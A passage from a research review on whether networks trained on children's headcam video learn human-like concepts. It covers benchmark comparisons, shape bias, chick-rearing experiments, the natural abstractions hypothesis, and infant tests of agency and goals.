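| Choosing one of four pictures for a word, age 3 to adult | lower | 0.740 | 0.205 | 0.740 | 0.091 |
| Choosing one of four pictures for a sentence, ages 11–12 | lower | 0.911 | 0.732 | 0.908 | 0.028 |
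| Infants looking at pairs of pictures | higher | 0.138 | −0.081 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| Adults' odd-one-out choices | higher | 0.175 | 0.397 | 0.054 | not given |

On the toddlers' task, CVCL's score was about a third of the way from the untrained network's to people's. With four pictures to choose from, CVCL did no better than the untrained network. Its score of 0.740 is probably what a network gets by treating every picture as equally likely, which is the best that a network with no useful information can do by adjusting $\beta$.

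Vocabulary may explain part of this failure. Lin and colleagues found that 21% of the words in the four-picture task never occur in BabyView's transcripts, and CVCL learned from a much smaller set. The toddlers' task has only 75 questions covering 28 words, so small differences between networks' scores on it aren't reliable.

Tan and colleagues took CVCL's result on the infants' task as a sign that its visual representations are more like infants' than those of the web-trained networks are. This is hard to accept because the untrained network scored 0.246, almost as high as the score from comparing one half of the infants with the other. Infants' looking times for these pictures may depend largely on brightness, contrast or colour, which a random network preserves and training tends to discard. In that case, a high score shows how little training has changed a network and is not evidence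 that it shares infants' categories.

The comparison with adults is more encouraging. CVCL's correlation of 0.175 is low, but it is three times the untrained network's. CVCL learned from 600,000 frames, yet it scored close to three web-trained networks that learned from 14 million to 9 billion images and got between 0.185 and 0.192. It scored higher than a fourth, which got 0.127. This fits Ke and colleagues' finding that CVCL represents objects much better than it names them.

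Even so, a correlation with THINGS may reflect only broad categories, as the shoe example suggests. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested this for 27 networks, none of which learned from children's data. Most of the trained networks looked about equally human by ordinary correlation. Networks trained on labelled photographs and those trained contrastively on images alone both scored about 0.4, and versions of CLIP scored about 0.5.

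The team then made the test harder by hiding which object was which. A program received people's table of similarities and the network's table, both without labels, and had to match the objects using only the pattern of similarities. This is like laying one unlabelled map of cities over another. If the two maps have the same shape, each city lands on itself. If $D_{ij}$ is the difference between objects $i$ and $j$ in people's table and $D'_{kl}$ the difference between objects $k$ and $l$ in the network's, the program looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

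$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how much of object $i$ the program assigns to object $k$.

About 20% of the 1,854 objects were matched to the same object in the human data with some versions of CLIP, and about 10% with some of the networks trained on labels. Networks trained on images alone stayed at chance level, and their highest share was 1.5% even in the best of 500 attempts. They did somewhat better on broad categories such as animals and tools. In the best attempts, those with contrastive training put about 25% of objects in the right category, where chance was about 15%. A clustering method also recovered people's broad categories from these networks about as well as from networks trained on labels.

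Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is important for the finer distinctions. The amount of data can't easily explain the difference, because one of the image-only networks had learned from a billion pictures, while one of the best versions of CLIP had learned from 12 million captioned ones. But the method is unstable. For several other versions of CLIP, the solution the program selected was near chance, and scores rose only when the researchers used the answers to pick the best attempt.

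If the conclusion holds, networks that learn from headcam frames alone should form roughly human groups, such as animals and vehicles, but arrange the objects within each group differently than people do. The clusters that Orhan and Lake found in the network trained on Sam's video fit this prediction. Adding speech should make the arrangement more human-like, but speech in headcam recordings so rarely describes what is in view that it may not help much. Running the same test on CVCL and on a network trained on Sam's frames alone would show whether speech helps.

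### Agreement within and between child-trained networks

Vong and colleagues also computed how similar CVCL's embeddings of different concepts were to one another, first using pictures of the concepts and then using their names. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.37, so if CVCL represents pictures of cats and dogs as alike, it has some tendency to represent the words "cat" and "dog" as alike.

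The result is easy to over-interpret because it involves no human judgments. Training also produces some of the match by itself, since it moves each word's embedding towards the embeddings of the frames that occur with it. If every word's embedding were exactly the average of its frames' embeddings, the correlation would be 1.

People do not arrange pictures and words in perfectly matching ways either. In *Structural Alignment Across Visual and Linguistic Modalities*, Li had 49 children aged about eight or nine and 40 adults arrange 12 cards on a grid, placing related things closer together. They did this once with pictures and once with written names, for household items and for fruit and vegetables. The average correlation between a person's two layouts was 0.14 to 0.17 for children and 0.41 to 0.47 for adults.

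CVCL's 0.37 falls between these, but this doesn't show that its concepts are more mature than an eight-year-old's, because Li's participants had a harder task. Comparing a whisk with a ladle or a hammer is harder than comparing a cat with a car. Each layout was also a single noisy attempt. When Li averaged the layouts within each age group, the differences between pictures and words shrank, though the children still showed a weaker match than the adults. The study is more useful as a warning that human similarity judgments change with age and with how researchers collect them.

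For networks trained on different children, the main evidence is still that their maps of the ImageNet categories are 93% similar to the map from adults' headcam video. The calculation is cruder than this figure makes it look, because Orhan and Lake first reduced each category's average embedding from hundreds of numbers to two.

Shuffling the categories would bring the similarity between Sam's network and Alice's close to zero, so it isn't just a result of the embeddings having many dimensions. But the published averages leave out the untrained network, which is the baseline that matters. Two networks that respond mainly to colour and outline will place green reptiles near green insects even if they have learned nothing about animals. Measuring how much each picture's nearest neighbours overlap between the two networks, and comparing that with an untrained network, would be a much better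 test of whether they had formed the same categories.

### Shape and texture

People and networks may agree on familiar objects but disagree on new ones. Children who have learned some nouns tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, which is called the shape bias. If an adult calls a wooden U-shaped object a "dax", the children will usually accept a metal U as another dax but not a wooden block.

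In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". This is now a well-known example of networks that are accurate on ordinary photographs but have learned a different rule from people.

How researchers test the networks also affects the result. In 2022, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake adapted the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures to resemble the test that psychologists give to children, in which the child matches one object to another instead of naming it. The networks preferred shape in this test, so at least part of the texture bias comes from how a network assigns labels rather than from its embeddings.

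Networks trained on headcam video also do poorly at separating objects from their surroundings, which a network must do before it can show a preference for an object's shape.

The order and quality of visual experience may matter as much as its content. A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, and vision sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues (2025) combined decades of measurements of this process into a "developmental visual diet". They trained networks on pictures whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved as a child's vision does. These networks relied on shape more than any previously reported, recognised abstract shapes better, and coped better with distorted pictures. They outperformed much larger models trained on far more data.

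A plausible explanation is that blur removes fine texture, so a network that starts with blurred pictures has to rely on overall shape and keeps doing so later. The result is good evidence that a human-like bias can come from how experience changes over time, without a built-in rule about shape. But the pictures were ordinary photographs with category labels, so the experiment doesn't show that headcam footage from a child would produce the same bias. The headcam recordings also start too late to cover the period when infants' vision is blurriest.

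### More abstract comparisons

A network can still find shape in the picture. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 trained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In each trial, the participant saw a sample and chose the picture that matched it. The three tasks grew more abstract. The first depended on the likeness of ordinary objects, the second on how regular a shape was, and the third on relations between things.

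The choices of both the networks and the monkeys differed more from those of human adults as the tasks became more abstract. However, the networks' internal similarities shared some structure with those of every human group. How closely a network matched people depended on its design, size and training, and on whether it had learned with language.

The researchers suggest that a network which fails to behave like an adult may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution. But monkeys and networks can both differ from adults without resembling each other in any deeper way. The case would be stronger if monkeys and networks chose the same wrong pictures. It is safer to conclude that agreement on concrete objects does not predict agreement on relations, so scores for cups and cars give little reason for confidence about more abstract concepts.

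### Raising chicks and networks on the same input

A headcam records only a fraction of what a child experiences, so comparing models with children always leaves doubt about whether they had the same input. Justin Wood and colleagues at Indiana University remove most of this doubt by working with newborn chicks. They hatch the chicks in darkness and raise them in a chamber with screens for walls, where the only object a chick sees is one the researchers display. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so the researchers can test recognition by showing that object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another, then recording which screen the chick stays near.

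Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built the same chamber in a video game engine. They recorded what a simulated animal saw as it moved around and trained networks on those images. The networks recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks did. In 2023 the group got the same result with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. For this task at least, the networks did not need more data than a newborn animal does.

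In a later experiment from the group, chicks raised with one object on one background recognised it against new backgrounds. The researchers then placed several kinds of learning system in simulated chicks and raised them in a matching virtual chamber. None of the simulated chicks recognised the object against new backgrounds, because they had learned the object and its background together.

The headcam networks have the same weakness, and Orhan and Lake suggested that more varied backgrounds might fix it. The chicks saw only one background, so an animal's visual system can evidently solve the problem without variety. This suggests that the learners work differently, perhaps because chicks have a built-in tendency to separate objects from their backgrounds. The chick result is some of the best evidence against the idea that networks generalise less well than animals only because their data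 is poorer. But a chick may depend more on inborn abilities than a human infant does.

### Which people a network should resemble

People disagree with one another even about ordinary objects, but all these comparisons treat human judgment as a fixed target. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest possible accuracy on the THINGS odd-one-out test at about 67%. A network that always predicted the most popular choice would reach this, missing only the third of answers that went to other objects. With the usual correction for guessing, the same network would score only 51%.

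Two individuals agree less often still. If every triplet split people 67%, 17% and 16%, a pair of people would make the same choice in about

$$0.67^2+0.17^2+0.16^2\approx 50\%$$

of cases. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because people are nearly unanimous about some triplets and evenly divided about others. A network that reproduced one person's concepts exactly would therefore look mediocre beside one that predicted the majority.

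Carelessness or indecision explains only some of this disagreement. Marti and colleagues (2023) collected similarity and feature judgments for words naming animals and US politicians. They grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern and estimated how many patterns the whole population would contain. Even common nouns had at least 10 to 30 measurably different meanings. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others shared their meaning.

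An average over thousands of people may describe a concept that hardly anyone holds. If half of a population thinks of penguins mainly as birds and the other half mainly as swimming animals, the average places penguins equally close to robins and seals. A network could match that average perfectly without matching any one person's concept of a penguin.

The variants that Marti and colleagues found are differences in detail among people who can talk about penguins without confusion. A network that represents a cup as more similar to a table than to a mug would still fall outside the human range. A reasonable standard is that a network should agree with a randomly chosen person about as often as another person of the same age and background does. It should also do clearly better than an untrained network of the same design, both on objects within a category and across categories.

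On the THINGS test, a network with human-like concepts would agree with individual people a little over half the time. A network that scored near 67% would predict people's answers better than any single person does, which is useful but different from having human-like concepts.

On simple tasks, some networks already match people as closely as people match each other. On DevBench's toddler task, two web-trained networks scored 0.008 and 0.009, slightly better than the 0.010 that Tan and colleagues got by comparing one half of the toddlers with the other. The 0.010 slightly overstates how much toddlers differ, because each half contains fewer children and so more noise. CVCL scored 0.060, which is much worse. On the four-picture task, CVCL is no closer to people than a network that has learned nothing, so individual differences among people can't account for the gap.

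## What the results say about the natural abstractions hypothesis

The natural abstractions hypothesis gives a reason to expect networks and people to form similar concepts even though they learn differently. The alignment researcher John Wentworth was working on it by early 2020 and announced a project to test it in 2021. It combines three claims:

1. To predict how one part of the world affects things far away, a learner needs only a short summary of that part.
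2. Many kinds of learner find roughly the same summaries.
3. These summaries are mostly the concepts that people use.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movements of single hairs on the cat, because noise soon swamps their effects. The cat's position and direction matter a great deal, and would also matter to an animal with quite different aims. Many animals therefore have reason to track the same few facts about the cat.

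Some of the claims could be true and others false. Networks might agree with one another but not with people, or the world might allow many equally short summaries and each learner might use a different one.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets two conditions for calling a latent natural. One of its examples is a container of gas at a steady temperature. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact states of two well-separated regions of the gas, down to the position and speed of every molecule, and let the latent $\Lambda$ be the temperature.

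*Mediation* means that the parts are independent once the learner knows the latent:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

If you know the temperature, studying the molecules in one region won't help you predict those in the other.

*Redundancy* means that each part is enough to work out the latent:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }i$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the latent, in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is small. Measuring the temperature in either region gives nearly the same answer.

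Mediation ensures that the latent contains everything the parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that a learner can still recover the latent when any one part is missing. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay for a wider audience, points out that a single dog may have three legs, so one dog is not enough to show what dogs are generally like. For the concept of a dog, the parts therefore have to be large random groups of dogs.

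Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latents, both satisfying mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then Bob's latent determines it. This is because either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, so the two share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they hold the same information in different forms.

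Alice also needs redundancy to get this guarantee. Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, because either satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine it.

So the guarantee requires little of Bob. If his latent is a list of every molecule's speed, it determines the temperature, but he may never have calculated it. Likewise, a linear probe can separate cups from bowls in a network that doesn't group cups together. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to represent natural latents more directly, because memory is limited and a natural latent is the smallest sufficient summary. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. The intuition also fits some concepts badly. The general properties of dogs include their shared genome, which takes up over a gigabyte, and people recognise dogs without having memorised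 it.

Child-scale networks also don't meet the theorem's condition that both learners already make the same predictions. No network trained on headcam video predicts a child's surroundings as well as the child does. So we can't use the theorem to work out what these networks should have learned, and any predictions about that have to come from the hypothesis.

### How much data a natural summary needs

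A biased coin shows why a learner can miss a natural summary. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance $p$ of landing heads, and the parts are three single tosses. The tosses are independent given $p$, so $p$ satisfies mediation. But one toss gives very little information about $p$, so redundancy fails. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argues that no other quantity would do better, so the three tosses have no natural latent.

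If the parts are two large batches of tosses, each batch gives a good estimate of $p$, and $p$ becomes approximately natural. The typical error of the estimate from $n$ tosses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a fair coin, the typical error in the estimate of $p$ is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. A batch of 100 will usually distinguish a coin with $p=0.5$ from one with $p=0.7$, but not from one with $p=0.52$. With 10,000 tosses, the difference of 0.02 is four times the typical error. A summary can therefore be natural over large samples even when a small sample isn't enough to estimate it accurately.

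Wentworth and Lorell work out a case with two batches of 1,000 tosses, in which every value of $p$ is equally likely at the start. The latent is whether most of the first batch came up heads. Someone who sees only the second batch is left with an average uncertainty about the latent of 0.058 bits, where 1 bit means having no idea. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. The theorem then implies that $p$ determines the latent to within about 0.12 bits.

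For everyday concepts, each batch is one person's experience. You and I agree on what "dog" means although we have seen different dogs, so each of us must have been able to learn the concept from the dogs we saw. Training a network on one child's recordings comes close to testing this directly, but Sam's 61 hours of video cover just under 1% of his waking time. If hours were like independent tosses, the error in an estimate from them would be about ten times as large as in one from his whole experience. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so each frame adds much less information than an independent toss would. When a network trained on this footage fails to learn a fine distinction, the sample may be too small.

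### The argument from word learning

Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence from human development is that children can learn a new word from only a few examples, sometimes just one. Their essay *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* explains why this is surprising. If pictures are made of three black or white pixels, there are 8 possible pictures and $2^8=256$ ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog". Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining ways, so a learner with no preference among them would need labels for all eight. With a million pixels, the learner would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled pictures, far more than there are atoms in the known universe.

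Children can learn a word from about five examples, so something must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell think that learning without labels did most of this narrowing. On their account, a child notices clusters of similar things in the world, which other people notice too. To learn a word, the child then only has to attach it to the right cluster.

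Something almost certainly narrows the candidates, but the inborn biases people share could do that too. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people form the same concepts because they have nearly the same learning algorithm and live in similar surroundings. He doubts that anyone could describe the concepts without describing that algorithm. For example, "behind" implies a viewer in a certain place, and "contaminate" implies someone who prefers things clean. Wentworth largely accepted this for words that carry human values, but not for visual words like "edge", since researchers have found edge detectors in image networks.

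Psychologists who study word learning also give prior knowledge a large role. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains learning from one or a few examples as a combination of prior knowledge about plausible meanings and the pattern in the examples. If someone uses a new word for three Dalmatians, it probably means Dalmatians, because three dogs chosen at random would rarely all be the same breed. *Word learning mechanisms* (He and Arunachalam, 2017) calls the task of learning words insurmountable without mechanisms for filtering what the child sees and hears.

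Neither position requires the knowledge to be inborn. Children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object and not its colour or one of its parts. Aslin and Wang (2021) discuss the possibility that children learn this from speech, in which words for properties are less frequent than ordinary names for objects. If so, what looks like an inborn bias could come from the child's data.

Evidence from people can't easily separate these explanations, because people share both a world and a kind of brain. A network trained on a child's recordings shares much of the child's world but has no human brain. If the narrowing comes from human biases, such a network should need many examples of each word.

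Vong and colleagues' estimates imply that, in Sam's home, the network learned many common words from the equivalent of no more than about 14 labelled examples each. It did far worse without its earlier training on video alone. As Wentworth and Lorell's account predicts, a general-purpose network found candidate meanings from video, then needed a modest number of examples to attach words to them.

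Outside Sam's home, the results favour the rival explanation. The best test of whether a network has narrowed the candidates is how well it does with few labels. Orhan's 2021 estimate of the video needed to match people on ImageNet rose from a few years to hundreds of thousands of years when few labels were used. Further evidence comes from chicks, which recognised an object against backgrounds they had never seen, whereas networks given matching input failed. Learning without labels seems to narrow the candidates enough for familiar rooms, but animals probably have something more that helps in new ones. A better training method might supply it too.

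### What the hypothesis predicts at child scale

In a strong version of the hypothesis, any learner that becomes good at predicting a child's surroundings will form the concepts people use. In a weak version, there are a limited number of good ways to summarize the world, including human concepts, and each learner finds some of them. Which ones it finds depends on its senses, its data and how it learns. The weak version is close to a claim that Chan, Lang and Jenner identify in Wentworth's work, that most learners use subsets of the same abstractions.

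Neither version comes with ready-made forecasts for headcam networks, but these seem to follow:

| Test | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Categories without labels | The network groups things as people do, including everyday kinds such as cups and bowls | The network finds broad, obvious kinds first and may miss finer ones |
| New words | A few clear examples are enough in any setting | A few are enough for categories the network has already found |
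| Physical events | Any training method that predicts video well finds objects and how they move | Some methods find them from a given amount of video and others don't |
| Different designs | Networks end up with the same concepts | Networks end up with overlapping sets of concepts |

Networks trained on headcam video without labels form some human-like categories, but mainly broad ones, which fits the weak version of the hypothesis. More video may not be enough to support the strong version, since even a network trained on a billion pictures and no words failed Takahashi and colleagues' test of matching individual objects.

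The theory also helps explain why these networks rely so much on backgrounds. DINO trains a network to give the same output for two crops of one frame, which roughly means keeping whatever the network can recover from either crop. This is very similar to the theory's redundancy condition. A cup may meet that condition, but the kitchen around it meets it better, because the kitchen appears in nearly every crop. The kitchen is therefore a good natural latent over the crops of a frame. To find "cup", the network would have to compare different sightings of cups in different places, and a child's home provides few of those. So a network that learns rooms instead of cups may still have found the structure in its data.

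The natural abstractions hypothesis treats a category as natural if a learner can recognise its members from several clues, so that losing one does little harm. For example, you can identify a dog from its face, its fur or its bark. CVCL, the network that learned words from Sam's recordings, lacked this robustness because for many words it had apparently learned a summary that depended on Sam's house.

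The network may still have contained the better summary. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that it had found many of the right candidate concepts but then attached words to them badly. Weak word learning is therefore poor evidence against natural abstractions in general, though it does count against the strong version's prediction that attaching words should be easy.

The results that best support the hypothesis concern objects and motion. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses a chair as an example. If you know the chair's shape and how one leg has moved, you can work out how the rest has moved, so the chair's position and orientation are redundant across its parts. Its shape is redundant across time, because you can measure it at any moment. The essay on semantics builds on this with a rough model in which nouns such as "teacup" name clusters of shapes, and verbs and phrases such as "free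 fall" name clusters of movements.

Aw and colleagues' Zero-shot World Model learned something very like this from BabyView, namely which points move together. The objection that the researchers supplied the concept of an object is weaker here than in the debate about innate knowledge, because on Wentworth and Lorell's account, much of what makes something an object is that its parts move together.

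V-JEPA 2 is harder to explain under the strong version, because it also learns by prediction but failed the physical events test after training on the same footage. A defender could answer that V-JEPA 2 needed more data. Web-trained versions do pass the test, so for these short events the learning rule may affect only how soon a network finds the structure, not whether it does. But if supporters can dismiss every failure by saying the learner doesn't yet predict well enough, no result could count against the hypothesis. They need to measure how well a model predicts separately from whether it has the concept they are testing.

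### Where the agreement could come from instead

A network can agree with people because both learned from a world that people had already arranged. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), an essay that proposes a rival account, separates several things that learners may share: the laws of physics, a scale of roughly a metre and a second, a set of senses, and a record made by people. Headcam networks share all of these with a child, at least in part. For example, the camera records only the kinds of light that human eyes can see.

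Some critics conclude that networks are converging on the human view of the world, and that we have no evidence of convergence on the world itself. Wentworth's account is a partial answer, because it allows human-made things to be natural abstractions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses minivans and pickup trucks as an example. Manufacturers could change which clusters exist by building models that fill the gap between the two, but nobody can make the existing clusters disappear by looking at them differently. An alien studying our roads should therefore still notice both kinds.

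This answer defends the hypothesis but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. Success with cups and bowls, which people designed to differ, is weak evidence that learners would agree on things that nobody designed, such as kinds of weather or wild plants. Footage from cameras on wild animals would be a better test, and footage from sensors unlike human eyes would be better still.

The tests also build in human concepts, because researchers choose categories that people have names for and test whether a network can separate them. They rarely ask what other groupings the network has found, or how many of those would make sense to a person. Ke and colleagues' method gave every neuron the best label from a list of English words, so it couldn't have revealed a concept that people have no word for. A network could pass every test for cups and cars even if most of its categories were strange to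 us. That would be consistent with the second claim of the hypothesis but strong evidence against the third.

Finally, most of the networks use one of a few designs, and all adjust their weights in small steps to reduce an error. Agreement among them may come from these shared features, since even untrained networks can look alike on some similarity measures. The study of speech to three children is more convincing on this point because networks with six different designs formed similar broad word classes, although they learned from speech, in which people had already divided the world into words.

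Even the essay on semantics has this weakness, because its only test on real data doesn't compare different kinds of learner. Wentworth and Lorell ran the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 irises. Each run's labels held about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the runs mostly agreed.

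### Convergence without natural abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts and explains this by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast through water. But their shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look quite different. Similarly, two learners may share a concept because they face similar pressures and have similar designs, and the agreement may disappear when the design changes.

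The essay's main example is an experiment by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make them classify an apple as a toaster when people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that also made sense to people. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The pictures people had put online were enough to produce human-like concepts, but only once the design required consistency across resolutions.

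The best reply comes from a commenter on the essay, who argues that the pressures that matter are nearly universal because any learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If agreement required more than these pressures, the commenter would accept that the hypothesis was no longer strong in the way that matters. Learners with different senses should also share many concepts, even if each has some of its own.

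The child-scale results fit the convergent account better than they fit the strong version of Wentworth's account. A model trained on BabyView learned physical structure under one learning rule but not under another. Training first on blurred images, similar to what newborns see, gave models a more human-like preference for shape. How closely a model's concepts match people's seems to depend on training details like these at least as much as on the data.

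Choosing between the convergent account and the weak version is much harder, because both allow a learner's design to affect which concepts it finds. If the convergent account is right and the summaries come from the world, differences between designs should shrink as learners get better at prediction, whereas some should remain if the concepts depend on design. Today's child-scale networks predict too poorly to show which is right.

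### The limits of universality

Studies of larger networks have found some features that networks share and others that are unique to one network. Chan, Lang and Jenner review evidence that image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order. They also describe a 2023 study that Chan worked on, in which networks learned a simple algebraic task. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order. In another study, separate training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently. Brains vary too, as only some animals have a visual cortex with cells arranged in pinwheels according to the angles of the edges they respond to.

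Wentworth's position allows for some of this variety. Learners may track different properties of a rotating gear, such as its speed, mass or temperature, but none will track the exact motion of one atom inside it. The hypothesis requires only that they draw on the same fairly small set of properties. It also applies only to certain learners. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's working definition of these as many-part systems shaped by small local improvements, which seems to cover both evolved brains and trained networks.

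The reply is reasonable, but accepting it makes the hypothesis much less attractive. Someone who wants an AI system to share a particular human concept gains little from knowing that the system could learn it, without knowing whether it will.

The natural abstractions hypothesis also requires concepts to be distinct. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that two learners either share a concept or clearly don't. But Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a learner could track only a mixture $a\omega+bT$ of a gear's speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$. Changing $a$ and $b$ gradually would produce an endless range of slightly different concepts. Child-scale studies haven't tested whether learned concepts are discrete. A network that groups cups partly by shape and partly by kitchen looks rather like a mixture, though with more varied data it might settle on one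 or the other.

### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticise the research itself. When they wrote in March 2023, nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, it had produced no major empirical test. Many of its theorems applied only to infinitely large systems. Its definitions also depended on how someone divides the world into parts, so a different division could give different abstractions.

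Wentworth agreed with the complaint about infinite systems, and the 2025 theorems partly answer it because they cover a finite number of parts and include explicit error bounds. He responded to the complaint about the lack of experiments by saying that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly and that early tests can easily measure the wrong thing. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten people work in the field full time.

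Wentworth argued that the parts can be chosen by their location in space and time. Things mostly have direct effects only on what is close to them, so any learner has reason to divide the world into local pieces. The critics were not fully convinced, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass, which isn't local to any of them.

Headcam video can reasonably be divided into crops of one frame, frames from one afternoon, or sightings of different cups, and these choices lead to different latents. Locality explains why a learner might group the pixels of a mug together, but not why it should compare that mug with one in another house, and a category such as "cup" depends on that comparison. The essay on semantics acknowledges a similar gap, since its model of nouns doesn't specify which features of a shape the learner should use to form clusters.

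### Results that would count against the hypothesis

Even the strong version of the hypothesis allows for failures by networks that train on little data and predict poorly. CVCL's low score on images with a white background therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, and neither would another network's failure after training on a few hundred hours of footage.

A network that predicted well but used different categories from people would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis. It would have to match children at predicting what happens next in homes it had never seen, including what happens to hidden objects. Researchers would then list the network's categories before comparing them with human ones. If most of them cut across people's categories, and the network needed many examples to learn ordinary words, the strong version would be false. If networks with other designs each produced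 a set of categories incompatible with the others, that would be evidence against the weak version too.

The trend across networks matters more than the result from any single network. Researchers could train several designs with several learning rules on the same children's video, then measure how well each network predicts and how closely its categories match people's. On Wentworth's account, agreement with people should rise as prediction improves, even across very different designs. If agreement depended mainly on the design and stayed flat as prediction improved, that would favour the convergent account.

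Researchers could also test the theory without comparing networks, by checking whether human concepts are natural latents in a child's surroundings. For "cup", they would measure how well a classifier can recognise cups from any one clue, such as the handle, the rim or the way people hold them, and whether these clues are nearly independent given that the object is a cup. They would repeat this in many homes. If common words regularly failed both conditions while children learned them from a few examples, then something other than natural latents would be narrowing down the possible meanings.

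## Whether concepts of agency, harm and fairness emerge from child-scale data

AI alignment depends on concepts such as person, belief and harm, which are quite unlike "cup" and "ball". To follow an instruction such as "help these people without deceiving or harming them", a system must be able to tell who counts as a person, what they want and believe, and what would hurt them.

| Concept | Where an AI system would need it | What it depends on |
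|---|---|---|
| Agent | Telling people from equipment | Whether a goal or an outside push causes the movement |
| Goal | Doing the job someone meant | What the person is trying to get |
| Belief | Correcting a misunderstanding | What the person thinks is true |
| Harm | Avoiding injury and loss | Pain, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Permission | Using only what it may use | Who owns the thing and what they agreed to |
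| Fairness | Dividing work or money | What each person did, needs or was promised |
| Honesty | Reporting its own results | Whether the speaker believes the words |

Agency, harm and fairness are harder to learn than "ball" because they have no fixed appearance. Suppose a girl takes a cup out of her brother's hand. She may be stealing it, taking it to the sink because he asked her to, or having her turn in a game. The video frames could be identical in all three cases, and a network that groups frames by appearance would then group them together.

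Such concepts could still be natural abstractions. A person's goal affects where they look, what they reach for and what they say, so an observer can work it out from several independent clues. But the clues are spread over minutes or days, and the Zero-shot World Model, for example, receives only two frames less than half a second apart.

### Agents and goals

The most direct comparison of infants and networks uses the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, which Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed so that both could take the same test. It consists of silent cartoons in which a simple shape without eyes or limbs moves around a grid seen from above. Each test first shows eight films in which the shape behaves consistently, then an expected and an unexpected ending.

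In one task, a shape repeatedly moves to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object should be surprised if the shape goes to the old location, where the other object now sits. In another task, a shape detours around a barrier to reach an object. Once the barrier is gone, an observer who expects agents to be efficient should be surprised if the shape still takes the detour.

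Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave these tasks to 11-month-olds over video calls, with about 48 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in both tasks just described. They showed no clear difference in the other four, which covered questions such as whether a new agent shares the old one's preferences.

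Stojnić and colleagues also tested three neural networks, measuring each network's surprise by its largest prediction error. None predicted that the shape would pursue the object. One predicted that it would return to the old location, and the other two predicted neither outcome more strongly. All three predicted that a shape that had moved efficiently would keep doing so, and this effect was stronger than in the infants. But if the shape had earlier wandered for no reason, the networks no longer predicted efficient movement. The researchers say that infants still expected it, but their evidence is that they found no difference between the infants' results on two tasks, and the infants' result for the wandering shape was not significant by itself.

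Overall, the networks matched the infants less well than a hypothetical observer that was never surprised. The typical gap from the infants' scores was 0.14 for that observer and between 0.30 and 0.49 for the networks. The observer came closer partly because the infants' own effects were small.

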